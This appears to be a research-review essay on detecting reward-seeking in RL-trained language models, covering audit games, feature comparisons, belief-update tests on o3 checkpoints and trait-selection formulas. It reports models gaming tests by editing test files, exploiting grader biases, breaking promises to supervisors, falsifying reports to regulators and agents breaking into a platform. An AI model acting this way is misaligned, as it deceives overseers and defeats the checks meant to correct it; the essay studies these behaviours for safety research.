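| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
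| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviours, then the same kind of feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Odd answers, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find them | Over 70 |

Team 1's only active researcher gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then inspected the features active at the final full stop. A feature for reward-model biases was almost 200 places down the list. Team 2 first found a feature active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. The team later listed the model's odd behaviours in a prompt, and the eighth most active feature was for reward-model biases.

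Access to the training data helped a great deal with both results. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and here those texts were the invented documents, which explained the biases outright. Marks and colleagues later entered Team 1's sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and the 20th result was one of the invented documents. The search didn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success isn't good evidence that the feature revealed something hidden inside the model.

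Other results are better evidence for the features. The features were also active when the model exploited a bias without mentioning reward models, for example by adding chocolate to a recipe. Searches of the documents usually failed to find examples like these. Marks and colleagues also checked which features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply in 100 ordinary conversations. Only 83 of about a million were active more than 90% of the time, and two of those 83 were for reward-model biases.

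A representation of what graders prefer was active at the start of nearly every reply, even though the prompts were ordinary questions. This may be the clearest example of a prominent grader representation in any of these studies, but it is unclear which stage of training produced it. Many of the documents discuss AI assistants and reward-model biases together, which alone could make the features active whenever the assistant is about to reply. Training on the documents taught the model about the biases but did not make it exploit them more than the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Measuring the two features at that checkpoint would show whether they became more active when the model later learned to exploit the biases.

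Marks and colleagues briefly tried stage-wise diffing, which compares features across training stages, and found it ineffective, though they did not study it enough to be confident in that result. The features that helped the auditors came from examining the final model alone.

### Causes, consequences or traces of the text

The features in these studies could help cause exploits, result from learning them, or come from the training text whether or not a model cheats.

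The claim that these features cause exploits has the weakest support. Steering with the persona and deception features can produce malicious or deceptive answers, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether suppressing them makes a model cheat less on tests. Marks and colleagues found that steering their features had large effects on the exploitation of reward-model biases. For some biases, though, strengthening the feature made the biased answer less likely, which the team could not explain. The experiment without documents is better evidence that information about the grader mattered, but it doesn't identify which features carried that information.

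The evidence that learning exploits affects other behaviour is stronger. The two o3-mini models trained on the same kinds of problems and learned from their own answers, so examples written by another model can't explain the difference in tool deception. Beigi and colleagues found that a model's misaligned answers outside programming increased as it got better at describing exploits. But neither study shows that a persona feature links the two changes, and the o3-mini result comes from one pair of runs.

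The rise of the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o seems most likely to be a trace of the training text. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code that people had written for real projects, and the feature hardly rose, whereas it rose strongly after training on insecure code that a language model had written for the experiment. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to activate the feature. It may respond to signs that the author meant to do harm, or to something about the style of synthetic examples, since the exploit examples were also synthetic.

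Applying the same search to models trained with RL would help separate these explanations. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* measures features at the last token before the reply, so differences in what the models write can't affect the result. Golechha and colleagues have released some checkpoints from their RL runs, so researchers could look for persona features in them and check whether those features rise more when the exploits work than when they are disabled. The models that learned exploits from hints in the prompt would be best for this, because they never trained on the invented documents.

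## Whether a stronger grader representation means the model pursues reward

If a grader representation grows stronger in a run that rewards exploits but stays the same in a run with a robust grader, and this pattern holds across several seeds, there are still at least three possible explanations. The model may understand tests better, since many exploits require knowing how a test works. It may have learned exploit habits that are triggered by cues in the prompt, such as the name of a test function. Or it may be reward-seeking, meaning it chooses actions because of what it believes its grader rewards.

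Exploits alone don't show which explanation is right. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, an AI playing a racing game learned to drive a boat in circles because this scored points. It exploited its reward but had no concept of a grader. In the second, a reward-seeking model could make its program return the expected test outputs, but it behaves just like an honest model because a grader would probably notice the exploit.

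Researchers can separate the explanations by changing what a model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. For example, they could lead a model that writes Python to believe that its grader prefers single quotation marks and that users prefer double ones.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Better understanding of tests | The model can describe the grader's preference but has no particular reason to put it above the users' |
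| Exploit habits | The model exploits as before when the usual cues are present, and its quotation marks don't change |
| Reward-seeking | The model uses single quotation marks, and switches to double ones if the two preferences are swapped |

More than one of these can be true of the same model, since reward-seeking requires some understanding of the grader. Earlier experiments don't settle the matter. Beigi and colleagues fixed two of their grader's weaknesses and the model switched to the third, but the fixes changed the actual reward, not only the model's beliefs about it.

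### Changing the belief without changing the task

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test of this kind and published it in July 2026 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues). They chose not to state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

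They instead fine-tuned the model on invented documents, much as Marks and colleagues did to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku about reward-model biases. For each preference of each authority, a language model generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and training manuals, written as if the preference were real. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, because the model under test could imitate that response.

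Changing one belief at a time did not work. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. The team therefore set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of each model on opposite versions of the conflict. If *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions rather than loops, then

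gap = *R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team mostly reports the gap in log-odds, replacing each *R* with log(*R* / (1 − *R*)), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 92%.

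To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the gaps for the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model's already did. A single gap is therefore hard to interpret, and a change in the gap from one checkpoint to another is better evidence.

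### The o3 checkpoints

The team applied the test to four checkpoints from an RL run that OpenAI used to improve the capabilities of its o3 model, without any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of programming style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.

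The gap towards the grader, averaged over 14 programming tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The gap towards the grader clearly grew on the short Python tasks and on a test involving a promise, but two of the other main tests gave mixed evidence.

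In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, even though it needs the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with documents about honesty instead of programming style, and measured how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
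|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before training on any documents. The gap therefore comes mostly from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly stopped the model from breaking promises. This would make sense if the late checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewards finished tasks. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

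Habits alone can't easily explain these results, because both copies of a checkpoint received the same prompts with the same cues, and better understanding doesn't explain why the model would follow the grader against its developer. But memory might account for some of the increase, since a model that thinks about graders more often may also recall the documents about them more often. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader wanted single quotation marks but not that the leadership wanted double ones, so it acted on a belief about the grader without knowingly choosing the grader over its developer. In another, it recalled both preferences and chose the grader's. The team selected both transcripts as examples, so they may not be typical.

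Højmark and colleagues considered several alternative explanations for the increase, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, but found none adequate. Comparing only answers in which the model recalls both preferences would help test whether the late checkpoint really favours the grader.

The change may not show in how often a model mentions graders. On a separate set of tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% and 32% of transcripts. But earlier work on the same run found that such reasoning increased, so the result may depend on the tests.

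#### Models that had learned exploits

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass the tasks by editing the test files. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap in comprehension use towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned exploits. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15.

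The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a habit of editing them shouldn't affect how a model builds a list. This result is some of the best evidence that rewarding exploits can make a model more responsive to its grader in general. But the comparison is with the original models, not with a robust-grader run, so ordinary RL may account for some of the increase.

### No effect in Olmo 3

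In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to replicate the result with Olmo 3. This open model has public checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

The method may have missed reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the results were reliable, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. vigji trained adapters (small sets of added weights), whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's weights. But they also found large gaps using adapters on gpt-oss-120b, so adapters alone are unlikely to explain a missed effect. A less capable model might also learn a preference from documents but fail to recall it while programming.

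The models themselves may also differ. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, while Olmo 3 is fine-tuned on examples and trained on preferences before RLVR. OpenAI's run was probably much larger and covered more kinds of task. A model trained with few graders may gain little from a general representation of what graders reward. Testing Olmo 3 with the exact recipe that worked on gpt-oss-120b, and then training it to exploit a flawed grader, would help show whether the method or the model explains the difference.

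Olmo's awareness of being tested does seem to increase during RL. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model says during safety tests that it is being evaluated. Such statements were very rare in pretraining, increased with fine-tuning on examples, fell sharply with preference training and increased again with RLVR. Their frequency roughly doubled between the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR.

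If both results hold for the same model and the same kind of task, Olmo became more aware of being tested without becoming more reward-seeking. A researcher comparing features might then find the increase in evaluation awareness and could easily mistake it for an increase in reward-seeking.

### How a representation can spread along with reward

A representation can become more common during RL without causing the answers to score well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common. Training makes a trait more common if answers with it tend to earn more reward than answers without it, even if something else about those answers earned the reward. Apollo Research wants to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers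 can address the cause.

Working separately, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for such changes and show that it is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an answer, such as the activation of a grader feature, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

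change in the average trait = covariance of ω and *s* + average of ω × Δ*s*

where both averages are over the old model's answers, and Δ*s* is the change in the trait's score on the same answer.

Suppose a grader feature has an activation of 1 on half of a model's answers and 0 on the rest. One training step makes the answers with the feature 20% more likely and the others 20% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the average activation rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because the model writes more answers that contain the feature. If the step also strengthens the feature by 0.1 on every answer, the second term adds another 0.1. This term measures how the model's activations change on the same text, as did the earlier comparison of old and new models on the same answers.

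Soubki and colleagues tested the covariance term by training a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. They tracked features at layer 12 and trained only the layers after it, so the layer 12 activations on any given text could not change. Features that had been more active on correct answers still generally became more active, and those less active on correct answers generally became less active, mostly within the first five steps. Features unrelated to correctness stayed near their starting levels. A feature can therefore become more prominent in a model's own answers even when the layers that compute it haven't changed.

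The changes between steps computed from their formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed changes. Because the equation is true by definition, this mostly confirms that they estimated its terms accurately. The equation explains a change after it has happened and does not forecast one.

They also showed that a trait the grader never checks can come to dominate a model's behaviour. They trained very small models on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. Models did not learn to follow suggestions that were right 25% of the time, which is chance with four options. But models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one.

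A grader representation could spread in the same way. If a model that represents the tests also checks its program more carefully, the extra checking could earn the reward, and the grader feature would become more common along with it. Reversing the model's representation of the grader's preference about quotation marks would then have no effect. Reward-seeking would also spread, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score well.

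#### Why the variety of tasks might matter

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a simple formula that may help explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's answers and those answers have an average advantage *Ā*, then each batch increases the behaviour's log-weight by

*c* × π × *Ā*

where *c* is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose a run has 100 equally common kinds of task. An exploit habit that works on only one of them can appear usefully in at most 1% of answers, while reasoning about the grader might help on all 100. If both are equally common and equally effective where they help, training pushes reasoning about the grader 100 times as hard. With only one kind of task, the habit has no such disadvantage.

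*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which reasoning about reward comes to dominate once the training tasks are diverse enough, even if it is rare at first. This remains a hypothesis for real models. The gpt-oss-120b model that learned exploits became much more responsive to its grader after RL on programming tasks alone, which is evidence that diverse tasks aren't always necessary, though the model already tended to respond to its grader before that training.

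### Finding the features that carry the belief

No published study appears to have combined the belief test with a comparison of features. Højmark and colleagues measured only behaviour. Anthropic intervened on related representations. Inhibiting them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly increased misaligned actions, and Højmark and colleagues note that steering Claude Fable 5 against its grader representation also lowered its reward on training tasks. But Anthropic did not change what either model believed its grader would reward.

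To combine the two methods, researchers would first measure the grader representation in an early and a late checkpoint of one RL run. They would do this before training on any invented documents, because thousands of documents about graders could themselves strengthen the representation. They would then make two copies of each checkpoint with opposite beliefs and run them on programming prompts that mention neither the grader nor a preferred style.

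Subtracting one copy's activations from the other's would reveal the changed belief but mostly cancel out the representation of the grader, because both copies learned about a grader. The difference would contain which style the grader prefers, the opposite change for the users, and perhaps a plan to write a comprehension. Gradients could help find which features in this difference most affect the choice between a comprehension and a loop. To find the grader representation, researchers would need a second direction, computed from pairs of prompts with and without an automated test.

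They would then ablate each direction in both copies and measure the gap again. In an invented example for the late checkpoint, the results might be:

| Intervention | Gap, grader against users | Gap, leadership against users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 points | 5 points |
| Ablate a control direction of similar size | 47 points | 5 points |
| Ablate the grader direction | 10 points | 5 points |

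These results would show that the model's preference for the grader depends on something along the grader direction. Researchers should also ask both copies what the grader prefers. If the copies can no longer answer, the ablation may have removed the memory of the documents. If they still answer correctly, the direction more likely connects the belief to the model's choice of action.

If the gap stayed at 50 points, the grader representation could have grown for another reason, such as a better understanding of tests, and the preference could have affected the program through a different mechanism. Comparing a run that rewarded exploits with a run that used a robust grader would then show whether learning exploits made the gap depend more on the grader direction.

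The gpt-oss-120b model that learned exploits would be a good place to start, because its gap is large and its original version is available for comparison. Olmo 3 has public checkpoints, but it would be a poor choice because it has no gap to remove.

### There may be no single grader feature

This plan assumes that a model has something like one representation of its grader. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, writes that there is "not always a single conceptual grader", although models often search for a literal one. They also seem to reason about which graders different kinds of task are likely to have. A model might therefore have one feature for unit tests, another for a reviewer who reads its final report and a third for a list of marking criteria. Ablating the unit-test feature could stop exploits on programming tasks without affecting exploits on other tasks.

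The model may not be pursuing reward either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour about equally. For instance, a model that cares only about passing tests would earn the same reward on tested programs as one that cares about pleasing a grader. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* includes the argument that o3 wants to solve the task only in certain programming contexts, and would not take direct control of its reward even if it could.

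The promise experiment is some evidence against a simple drive to finish tasks. The late checkpoint almost stopped breaking its promise when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. A model driven only to finish tasks should have kept breaking it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. The model could be following a learned rule to do whatever an examiner seems to want, or pleasing the grader to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count all three as reward-seeking.

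Meinke, who supervised their study, believes that reward-seeking is widespread in current models. He cites the 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that attack, so he argues that the agents carried it out in pursuit of a high score. However, a general tendency to overcome any obstacle to a task could have led to the same attack. Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" and "grader-sycophancy", because a model may be trying to please any overseer it imagines, without thinking about training reward.

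The belief test measures only behaviour, so it works even if these ideas have no shared representation, but the search for features would have to change. Researchers could search separately for the features that matter in unit tests, written reports and other kinds of grading, ablate them as a group, and check whether ablating the features found in one setting also reduces the gap in another.
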